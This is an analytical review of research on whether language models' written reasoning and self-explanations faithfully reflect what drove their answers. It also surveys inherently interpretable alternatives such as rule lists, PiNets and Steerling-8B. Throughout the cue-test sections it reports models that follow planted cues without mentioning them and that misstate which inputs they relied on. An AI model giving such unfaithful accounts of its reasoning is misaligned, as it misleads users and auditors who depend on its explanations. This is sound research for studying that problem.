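To test whether a model's written reasoning influences its answer, Lanham and colleagues changed the reasoning. They used a model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In the truncation test, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer. In the corruption test, they replaced one sentence with a mistaken version, let the model continue from there, and asked for an answer.

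One question was about a country where 30% of people own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly calculated that 24% of 30% is 7.2%. When the 24% in its reasoning was changed to 20%, it calculated 6%, which was not among the answer options, and chose 4.67%.

The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Without any reasoning, the model could answer 82% to 96% of the science questions, compared with 28% of the algebra problems. On seven of the eight tasks, a smaller model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than the large one did. A model may therefore depend less on its written reasoning as it becomes better at the task.

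In two further tests, replacing the reasoning with rows of dots didn't improve accuracy, so extra computing time alone didn't explain the benefit of reasoning. Paraphrasing the reasoning made little difference, which is evidence against a code hidden in the wording. These results are from 2023, but researchers still test reasoning by altering it. For example, *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) corrupts one step and deletes everything after it.

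Truncating or corrupting the written reasoning can show that an answer depends on it, but not whether the answer also depends on something the reasoning leaves out.

### Adding a cue

To find omissions, a tester can introduce a cause and check whether the model's text mentions it. Turpin, Michael and colleagues did this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added biasing material to prompts, such as worked examples whose answers followed a pattern of position. The models' answers followed the bias, but their reasoning gave other grounds. Later versions of the test have four steps:

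1. Ask a question without the cue and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a cue that points to a particular wrong answer.
3. Keep the cases where the model switches to that answer.
4. Check whether the model's text mentions the cue.

disclosure rate = (kept cases where the text mentions the cue) / (all kept cases)

Chen, Benton and colleagues report the best-known results in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They tested reasoning models, which are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before the final answer, using six kinds of cue with exam questions from many subjects and graduate-level science questions. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gives the disclosure rates in that study as 25% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning that omitted the cue tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it. When further training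 made models exploit cues more often, their reasoning still mentioned the cues less than 2% of the time.

Young applied the same six kinds of cue to 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The overall disclosure rate was 69.7%. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's size predicted its disclosure rate poorly.

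DeepSeek-R1 was in both studies, and its disclosure rate was 39% in the first and 74.8% in the second. Young suggests three reasons for the difference: his cues were more explicit, the model may have changed since the first study, and his judge had a broader definition of disclosure. A disclosure rate therefore depends on the cues and the judge as well as the model, and it would be a mistake to read the increase as progress.

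### What counts as mentioning a cue

The choice of judge matters even within one study. Young used Claude Sonnet 4 as his main judge and instructed it to decide whether the reasoning depended on the cue to reach its answer. His second method searched for phrases such as "professor believes", counted any match as disclosure, and passed the remaining cases to a panel of three other language models.

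| Cue | Cases | Disclosure, Claude Sonnet 4 | Disclosure, phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains an answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| An automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| The answer comes from unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

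Young concludes that models disclose social pressure, such as a professor's opinion, less often than rule-breaking. But the professor cue has the second-lowest disclosure rate with one method and the highest with the other. Much of the reasoning probably mentions the professor without giving that opinion as a reason for the answer. Whether this counts as disclosure depends on what the reader needs, because a mention may be enough to alert an auditor but doesn't explain the answer.

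A second difficulty is that an answer may switch for a reason other than the cue. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that a language model can give different answers to the same input on different runs, and warns against treating a single run as definitive. Young used settings meant to make outputs repeatable, but ran each combination only once. His sixth cue, which merely moved the target answer to the top of the list, produced 186 switches to that answer. If 186 of the switches after the first cue in the table were accidental, they would make up 29% of its 650 cases. In those cases, it would be correct for the text to leave out the cue. Repeating the uncued question several times, and keeping only questions with a stable answer, would reduce the problem.

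The tests also use mostly misleading cues. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. Its reasoning mentioned harmful cues 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A model that usually discloses misleading cues may therefore still leave out helpful ones.

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought and a shorter final answer for the user, and test results depend on which of the two is checked. In a rougher, keyword-only count, Young found mentions of the cue in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. He interprets the gap as systematic suppression of the information. But a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning, so the gap is evidence of suppression only if cues are omitted more often than other considerations that affected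 the answer. Whatever the cause, the omission is equally serious for a person who sees only the final answer.

### Is an omission unfaithful or merely incomplete?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that an omission doesn't always make an explanation unfaithful. A short text can't include everything that happens inside a large network, so it may be incomplete but accurate about what it does include. In cases where a cue changed the model's answer but the reasoning didn't mention the cue, they measured how much of the cue's effect passed through that reasoning.

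Suppose the cue is "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". Call the reasoning that the model writes without the cue R1 and the reasoning it writes with the cue R2. The tester can combine either text with either version of the question and record the probability P of answer B:

direct effect = P(B, given the cue and R1) − P(B, given no cue and R1)

indirect effect = P(B, given no cue and R2) − P(B, given no cue and R1)

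If B has a probability of 10% with R1 and no cue, and adding only the cue raises it to 40%, the direct effect is 30 percentage points. If swapping only the reasoning raises it from 10% to 35%, the indirect effect is 25 points.

With the professor cue, the indirect effect was statistically significant for all three small models tested, on all three sets of questions. The results varied more for other cues and larger models. For the reasoning model Qwen-3-32B, the indirect effect was negative when the cue was an answer key in the metadata, so the reasoning reduced the cue's influence.

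This is good evidence that reasoning can help produce an answer without mentioning the cue that shaped it. The cue changes the reasoning, which then changes the answer. The text may accurately give the considerations that led to B but leave out why they came up, and a reader may need to know that. For example, if a bank manager's note leads a model to focus on an applicant's debts, an explanation that mentions only the debts hides the manager's influence from the applicant.

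Zaman and Srivastava also argue that many omissions are due to limited space, because a model that writes more explanations will often mention the cue in at least one. With the professor cue, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned it approached 90% for Google's Gemma-3-4B, though it stayed below 50% for the other two small models. For cues in metadata or visual markers, writing more explanations made little difference.

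This argument is weaker. If each explanation has an independent probability p of mentioning the cue, then

P(at least one mention in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that mentions the cue in only 13% of its explanations (p = 13%) can still score 89% with 16 attempts (k = 16), because the score is the chance that at least one of them mentions the cue. Zaman and Srivastava reply that if disclosure were random, the score would grow similarly for every kind of cue. But if p is only 0.5%, the score after 16 attempts is 8%, so the flat results for some cues could reflect a very low p. Also, someone who reads only one explanation doesn't benefit from the other 15.

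Their judge was also unreliable. When they checked it against their own annotations, only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. They repeated two of their other tests on texts with none of the cue's words and reached the same conclusions.

### Explanations that improve predictions

Cue tests check for a particular omission, but an incomplete explanation can still be useful. Earlier experiments showed that step-by-step reasoning can greatly improve predictions of a model's answers, although most of the gain remains when the reasoning comes from another model. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* extends this kind of test to 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, using 7,000 pairs of similar cases.

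Every model's self-explanations raised the predictors' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11.0% to 36.5% of the possible improvement. Mayne and colleagues varied whether the explanation came before or after the answer, and reached the same conclusion when they used chains of thought instead. An explanation can therefore help a predictor even if it played no part in producing the answer.

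The normalised gain varied widely between tasks. It was 42.8% for predicting diabetes but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit. In one dilemma, staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course and gave the principle of not taking active measures as its reason. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The principle can't explain both choices, and the cases differed only in the gender of the people in each position.

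Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five of their predictors make the wrong prediction when given it. This happened 15.1% of the time for the smallest Qwen 3 model and 5.8% to 8.8% of the time for the GPT-5, Claude and Gemini models they list. They found little sign that the misleading explanations mainly concealed social bias. When the task was to predict someone's income, misleading explanations were more common if the two cases differed in education or occupation, but not if they differed in sex, race or age. Mayne and colleagues suggest that models have trouble describing how they use the most relevant facts.

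They also argue that cue tests will become uninformative as better models stop following cues. That hasn't happened for the open-weight models in Young's study, which switched to the cued answer in 20% to 45% of runs on average. But the objection applies to any model that almost always ignores the tester's cues, because its disclosure rate would depend on a handful of cases. Such a model's answers may still be influenced by factors that nobody thought to test as cues.

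People seem to gain less from these explanations than language models do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes/no questions, first without and then with its explanation of a related answer. Their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. But their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

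The volunteers' comments suggest that they did best when the explanation gave a criterion they could apply directly to the new question. But some abandoned a correct prediction because of a persuasive detail in the explanation. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer took this to mean that the model would judge police work dangerous.

Language models given the same prediction task had a different weakness, a tendency to assume that GPT-4 would repeat its first answer. When that answer was wrong and another language model had written the new question, explanations made the models predict a repeat 20 to 30 percentage points less often. But the models' predictions matched the volunteers' only about 60% of the time, so they are a poor substitute for human participants. Hong and Roth do not claim that the explanations are faithful, and they note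 that an explanation can improve predictions even if it is merely persuasive.

### Checking which input decided the answer

Free text is hard to test because it often makes no definite claim about what the model would do. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) tested only self-explanations that researchers can check against the model's behaviour, such as a list of important words. It found that faithfulness depended heavily on the model and the data set, and found no reason to trust free-text explanations more.

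Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, use checkable claims to study ten vision-language models, which accept both text and images. In one task, a model sees a film's plot summary and poster and lists the film's genres. It also states which genres it would have listed from the summary alone and from the poster alone. The researchers then give it each input alone and compare. An input counts as sufficient if it leads to the same list as both inputs together. Over all ten models, the results for films were:

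| Sufficient input | According to the models | When the researchers ran the test |
|---|---|---|
| Only the text | 48.8% | 25.5% |
| Only the image | 8.3% | 16.9% |
| Either one | 28.6% | 19.6% |
| Neither alone | 14.3% | 38.0% |

The models therefore overstated the role of the text and too rarely reported that they needed both inputs. The table compares overall shares, so even a perfect match wouldn't have shown that the models' reports were correct for individual films.

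In two mathematical tasks, the text and image contained the same information. The models claimed that either was sufficient in 92.6% of cases on one task and 88.3% on the other, but this was true in only 80.9% and 54.6%. The claims were reasonable as descriptions of the problems but wrong about the models, which could not read both formats equally well.

Javadov and colleagues also asked for predictions in the other direction. A model saw one input, answered, and predicted what it would answer if it also received the other input. For films, the median predicted rate of change was 9.6%, while the actual rate was 70.1%. Across all tasks, answers changed more often than predicted in 78 of 80 combinations of model, task and available input, and never changed in the other two. The 70.1% figure counts any difference in the list of genres as a change, but a looser matching rule still gave 62.9%.

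The wording of the prompt explains part of the gap. The prompt included a remark that repeating the current answer was normal if the missing input would add nothing. Without this remark, the predicted rate of change for films rose from 10.3% to 32.0% for the two models retested, still far below the actual rate. When a model did state that its input was insufficient, the missing input changed its answer in a median of 77.6% of cases for films. But the models gave this warning in a median of only 13.9% of the cases where the answer changed.

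On one task, models' self-explanations agreed with human annotations more often than a test of their behaviour did. The task has 55 questions about driving scenes, with six camera views divided into two sets, and people annotated which view contains the evidence. When the models said one set was decisive, it was the set containing the annotated view 97.3% of the time. The figure was 86.9% when the researchers inferred the decisive set from the models' answers to each set alone. Javadov and colleagues acknowledge that agreement with the annotations doesn't establish what an individual answer depended on. A model can know which camera shows a pedestrian, for example, without basing its answer on that view.

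Asking a model to explain itself can also change the behaviour being explained. The longer prompt lowered the open-weight models' performance by a median of 3.6 percentage points, and by 18.4 points on one mathematical task with both inputs. *From Plausible to Actionable* cites similar effects in other studies. The main gaps remained when Javadov and colleagues used the same prompt for both sides of the comparison. They ran the main tests without chains of thought, but found similar results when they repeated the tests with chains of thought on two small models.

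### How an explanation can predict well and omit the cause

The cue tests and the prediction tests seem to disagree because they measure different things. Suppose the lender's language model decides by income and debt, except in the 5% of applications that contain a manager's recommendation, which it always follows. Half of these recommendations reverse the decision the model would have made from income and debt. The model's explanations accurately describe how it uses income and debt but never mention the recommendation.

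A predictor gets 80% of the lender's decisions right without explanations. With them, it gets every decision right for applications without a recommendation and half for applications with one, or 97.5% overall. The normalised gain is (97.5 − 80)/(100 − 80), or 87.5%, more than twice the highest figure in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. Yet in the cases where the recommendation reversed the decision, the disclosure rate is 0%, and each of those applicants receives a false reason.

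Conversely, a model could mention every recommendation but describe its use of income and debt so vaguely that nobody could predict its other decisions. It would then have a disclosure rate of 100% and almost no gain.

The prediction test averages over a range of cases, so a rare cause has little effect on the score. The cue test selects the cases where one known cause changed the answer, so it doesn't measure how well the text explains the other cases. An analyst who wants to know generally how the model treats applicants can learn from explanations that improve predictions. An applicant who wants to know what decided one refusal can't rely on an average score. An auditor looking for the manager's influence can't either, but can remove the recommendation from the application and run the model again.

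Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is an average, which may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case. They also tested models that had no clear incentive to misreport their reasons, and leave open whether the explanations would be as useful if a model were trying to conceal its reasons.

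## Using models whose explanation is the computation itself

An auditor can test whether a manager's recommendation influenced the model by removing the recommendation and running the model again, but only if someone already suspects that it did. If the lender decided by a formula short enough to read, anyone could see which facts it used. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that decisions about matters such as bail and medical treatment should use readable models from the start.

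Rudin argues that an explanation that matched the model everywhere would equal the model, so people could use it and discard the original. Any other explanation must be wrong about some inputs, and whoever receives it usually can't tell which ones. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and she concludes that people can trust neither the explanation nor the model.

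An explanation can also match the outputs while using the wrong features. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear formula to the scores of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. The formula included race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all, and that its scores may correlate with race only through age and criminal history. If the scores have a curved relationship with age, a linear formula misses part of the effect of age, and that part can wrongly appear as an effect of race.

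### When an approximation is enough

Rudin's argument holds for surrogates, which give an output for every input, but not for narrower explanations. A statement such as "This applicant would have been approved with steady income" can be true of a model even though it is incomplete and couldn't replace the model. An exact explanation also doesn't always make the original model unnecessary, since the exact rules for a ReLU network can be as hard to read as its weights.

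Rudin objects that incomplete explanations often leave out what matters. In one of her examples, the heat maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same on one photograph of a dog. The maps show where the network found its evidence but not how it used that evidence.

Still, she accepts that approximations can be useful as summaries of a model's predictions, as long as nobody calls them explanations. She also describes a network for reading chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable" on the images, which identified the type of machine. She thinks even a post hoc explanation would have exposed this. A developer looking for faults can therefore benefit from an approximation that is sometimes wrong, but a defendant can't rely on one because his case may be among the 10% it gets wrong.

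### Does a readable model cost accuracy?

For data in columns with meaningful names, Rudin says there is often no significant difference in accuracy between simple and complicated models. She gives several examples from her own work and that of others:

- In a 2018 credit-scoring contest run by the company FICO, entrants had to build an opaque model and explain it afterwards. Rudin's team entered a readable model instead, which was as accurate as the opaque ones and won a prize.
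- When she helped to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1%. Reading the results and correcting the data improved the predictions much more.
- Three rules about age, sex and past crimes had similar error rates to COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors, on data from Broward County, Florida.

The COMPAS comparison shows that courts don't need a secret model. It doesn't show that three rules can match a complicated model learned from data, because experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin says it would be readable if its owner published it. Short models also need fewer entries, which leaves less room for clerical mistakes. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

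Rudin also offers a theoretical reason to expect accurate readable models. A limited data set usually allows many different models with nearly the same accuracy, and the more of them there are, the more likely it is that at least one is readable. This is a good reason to look for one, though every accurate model for a task might be complicated. She acknowledges that deep networks have brought major gains in computer vision, where the inputs are pixels.

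### Point scores, rule lists and additive models

A sparse linear model multiplies a few features by fixed weights and adds up the results. If the weights are small whole numbers, people can do the sum in their heads. Rudin shows one that predicts whether someone will be arrested within three years of leaving prison. It has five items, including one point for release at age 18 to 24 and minus one for release at 40 or over. The total converts to a risk by the formula

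risk = 1 / (1 + e^(1 − score))

A score of 1 means a risk of 50%, and a score of −1 means 11.9%. A program called RiskSLIM chose the items and points by minimising the prediction error plus a penalty for each item.

A rule list is a series of if–then rules in which the first match decides. The three rules that matched COMPAS predict an arrest within two years for:

1. Men aged 18 to 20.
2. Otherwise, anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences.
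3. Otherwise, anyone with more than three prior offences.

For everyone else, the prediction is no arrest. The program that found this list, CORELS, minimises

(share of training cases it gets wrong) + λ · (number of rules)

With λ = 0.01, a further rule has to correct at least 1% of the training cases to earn its place.

An additive model learns a separate curve for each feature and adds the curves' values to get the score. The loan scorer g is additive, but f needs an extra pair term for income and low debt. Without pair terms, changing one feature moves the score by the difference between two points on that feature's curve, whatever the values of the other features. A reader can therefore work out the effect of any change from the features' contributions, which was not possible with the Shapley values of f.

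All of these models can grow too large to follow. Rudin cites research suggesting that people can handle about seven items at once, and complains that older tree-building programs may use 200 conditions where five would do. Penalising size during training helps, but some tasks may need a large model. Every step of a deep decision tree is visible, but few people could predict its outputs for a range of applicants. Each applicant's result may still have a short explanation, because it depends only on the questions along one path.

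Small models can be difficult to build. Finding the best one is a hard computational problem, although CORELS solved it for the Florida data in under a minute. People also have to decide what counts as readable in their field and prepare suitable features.

### Networks that predict from their own attributions

Images and text have no short list of meaningful columns, so some researchers build readable parts into neural networks. Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, call an explanation aligned if the model constructs its prediction directly from it. Their networks, called PiNets, calculate a new set of coefficients for each input and then use them in a linear formula:

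prediction = a + Σ πᵢ(x)·zᵢ

Here x is the input, a is a constant, zᵢ is a readable feature such as one pixel, and πᵢ(x) is the coefficient the network calculates for that feature. For an image, the coefficients form a map of the picture.

Lobet and Chiaromonte first tested PiNets on detecting triangles in artificial images of circles, squares and triangles. PiNets could reach high accuracy but took about twice as long to train as ordinary networks. One version was accurate even though its maps located the triangles little better than chance. It had apparently computed the answer in its early layers and passed it on through coefficients that had no meaning in themselves. Versions that preserved the layout of the image produced much better maps, and marking the triangles in 25 training images improved the maps further.

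They also trained a PiNet to estimate how many pixels of a satellite image were flooded, without showing it where the water was. The overlap between its maps and hand-drawn ones was 0.256 for water, where 1 is a perfect match. A similar network trained on the hand-drawn maps scored 0.332.

The network that calculates the coefficients remains opaque, as Lobet and Chiaromonte acknowledge. The coefficients can also mislead people about the effect of changing the input. For example, a PiNet could compute f with the coefficients (x2, x1, 1), since x2·x1 + x1·x2 + x3 = f. At (1,1,1), each fact contributes one point, but losing steady income lowers the score by two points, because it also reduces the coefficient of low debt to 0. Another PiNet could compute f with the coefficients (2·x2, 0, 1), which give low debt no credit. Both explanations accurately describe the last step of their own network,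 but neither shows how many points the applicant would lose by running up debt.

### Logic networks that become formulas

Leandro (2026), in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, tries to make the whole network readable. His networks use Łukasiewicz logic, in which a statement can have any degree of truth from 0 to 1:

- a AND b = max(0, a + b − 1)
- a OR b = min(1, a + b)
- NOT a = 1 − a

Each neuron adds a constant to the sum of its weighted inputs, then limits the result to between 0 and 1. If a neuron has two inputs, each with a weight of 1, a constant of −1 makes it compute AND, and a constant of 0 makes it compute OR. The ReLU unit in network A computes x1 + x2 − 1, so it represents "steady income AND low debt". Training starts with fractional weights and pushes them towards −1, 0 or 1. If every neuron ends up matching a logical operation, the network is a logical formula and needs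 no separate explanation.

Leandro also adds connections that carry a layer's input past the layer and combine it with the layer's output. The neurons that combine the two always compute AND or OR if their constants settle at −1 or 0. This helps extend the method to deeper networks, but the neurons inside the layer have no such guarantee.

The results so far are poor. Leandro tried three training methods on six data sets, the largest with 9,898 training examples and 111 inputs. Every task had two classes, and average accuracy ranged from 47% to 71%. One method usually produced networks that gave every case the same answer. He doesn't compare the networks with standard models, so we don't know how much accuracy they lose.

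Leandro reports only one formula that he extracted without approximation, "NOT (body shape OR jacket colour)", for an artificial problem called MONK-3. It was right 97.2% of the time, but the same method averaged 71.4% over ten runs. The formula doesn't state which shape or colour it refers to, so a reader can't apply it as printed. When a neuron doesn't match a logical operation, the program substitutes the closest formula it can find. The result is then an approximation, and somebody has to measure its fidelity.

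A formula for diagnosing heart disease looks more useful because it uses only five of the 22 inputs, including blood pressure and the number of blocked vessels, and a doctor could work it out by hand. Leandro gives its accuracy as 85.0%. But this figure comes from one selected run and is hard to reconcile with his main results, which list an accuracy of 60.0% with no variation over ten runs of the same method on the same data.

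### A language model with built-in attributions

The largest of these attempts is Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model that the company Guide Labs described in August 2026. The developers' report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, presents two changes to the usual design.

The first concerns input words. Steerling learns by filling in masked tokens, which meets the validity condition in the developers' definition of faithfulness. The developers score the words using integrated gradients, with the mask as the baseline.

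Training with masks makes the masking test fair, but the scores can still fail it. Integrated gradients uses points partway between the mask and the real word, but training covers only the two ends. Words can also interact, as income and debt do in f, and then no single set of scores can predict the effect of every combination of masks. The developers track four measures of interpretability as their models grow, but none compares the scores with the measured effects of masking.

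The second change concerns the model's internal values. Just before the output, Steerling splits them into three parts that add up:

score of a possible next token = known concepts + unknown concepts + remainder

The known concepts come from a library of over 33,000 topics and styles, which other language models helped to compile and name. Each concept has an activation and a fixed effect on each token's score. If someone changes an activation at this point, multiplying the change by the fixed effect gives the exact change in the score. The result isn't guaranteed to be exact when the developers steer the model in their usual way, by altering earlier layers, because that also changes what the later layers compute.

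The names of the concepts are less certain than the arithmetic. A language model rated how well the names matched the words that the concepts promote, and the average was 3.77 out of 5. The developers warn that a concept called "sports" could also carry hidden information about gender. The known and unknown concepts together account for 87.6% of the contributions to the output, measured by size, but this figure doesn't show how much comes from named concepts. The many layers that calculate the activations are also opaque, and the developers don't claim that people can understand the whole model.

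Steerling's average benchmark performance is within about 10% of similar-sized open models, which used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. Because the models differ in many other ways, this comparison doesn't show how much the readable parts reduce performance. The developers also trained much smaller models with and without the concept layer, and found no sign that the layer reduces performance more as models grow. However, the layer made up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest models and only 4% in Steerling, so the small-model results may not apply to Steerling. Measuring the layer's effect at full size would require training the same 8-billion-parameter model without it.

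### When to choose a readable model

Someone building a new model for a high-stakes decision should try a readable one first, especially if the data consist of a modest number of meaningful features. Comparing the best readable model with the best opaque one on new cases will show any loss of accuracy. Rudin proposes requiring organisations that introduce opaque models to report the accuracy of readable alternatives. A stricter version of her proposal would ban an opaque model from certain decisions whenever a readable one performs as well.

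Judging by TREPAN's heart-disease results, a hospital that replaced its network with the extracted tree would lose 2.7 percentage points of accuracy. If it kept the network and used the tree as an explanation, the explanation would be wrong about the network's output for 5.9% of patients. Keeping the network may be right if the tree's extra errors would do serious harm, but the hospital should then test the network directly on the questions that matter to patients.

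The advantage of a readable model depends on using it to make the predictions. HingeEBM prints a short formula but can add a hidden model's output to the result, so reading the formula isn't enough to know how it makes predictions.

For low-stakes uses, a readable model may not be worth the effort. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) gives handwriting recognition and online advertising as examples. A new readable model also can't explain decisions that an opaque one has already made. An applicant refused last year needs to know how the old model responded to her application, and to find out, an investigator has to run experiments on that model.

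For images and text, the choice of model depends on which part of the computation the design makes readable. Steerling's concept layer may help a developer reduce the influence of a named topic on the next word. To check whether a postcode in the prompt affected the answer, an auditor should mask the postcode and run the model again. This test is fairer on Steerling than on a model that never learned to handle missing words.
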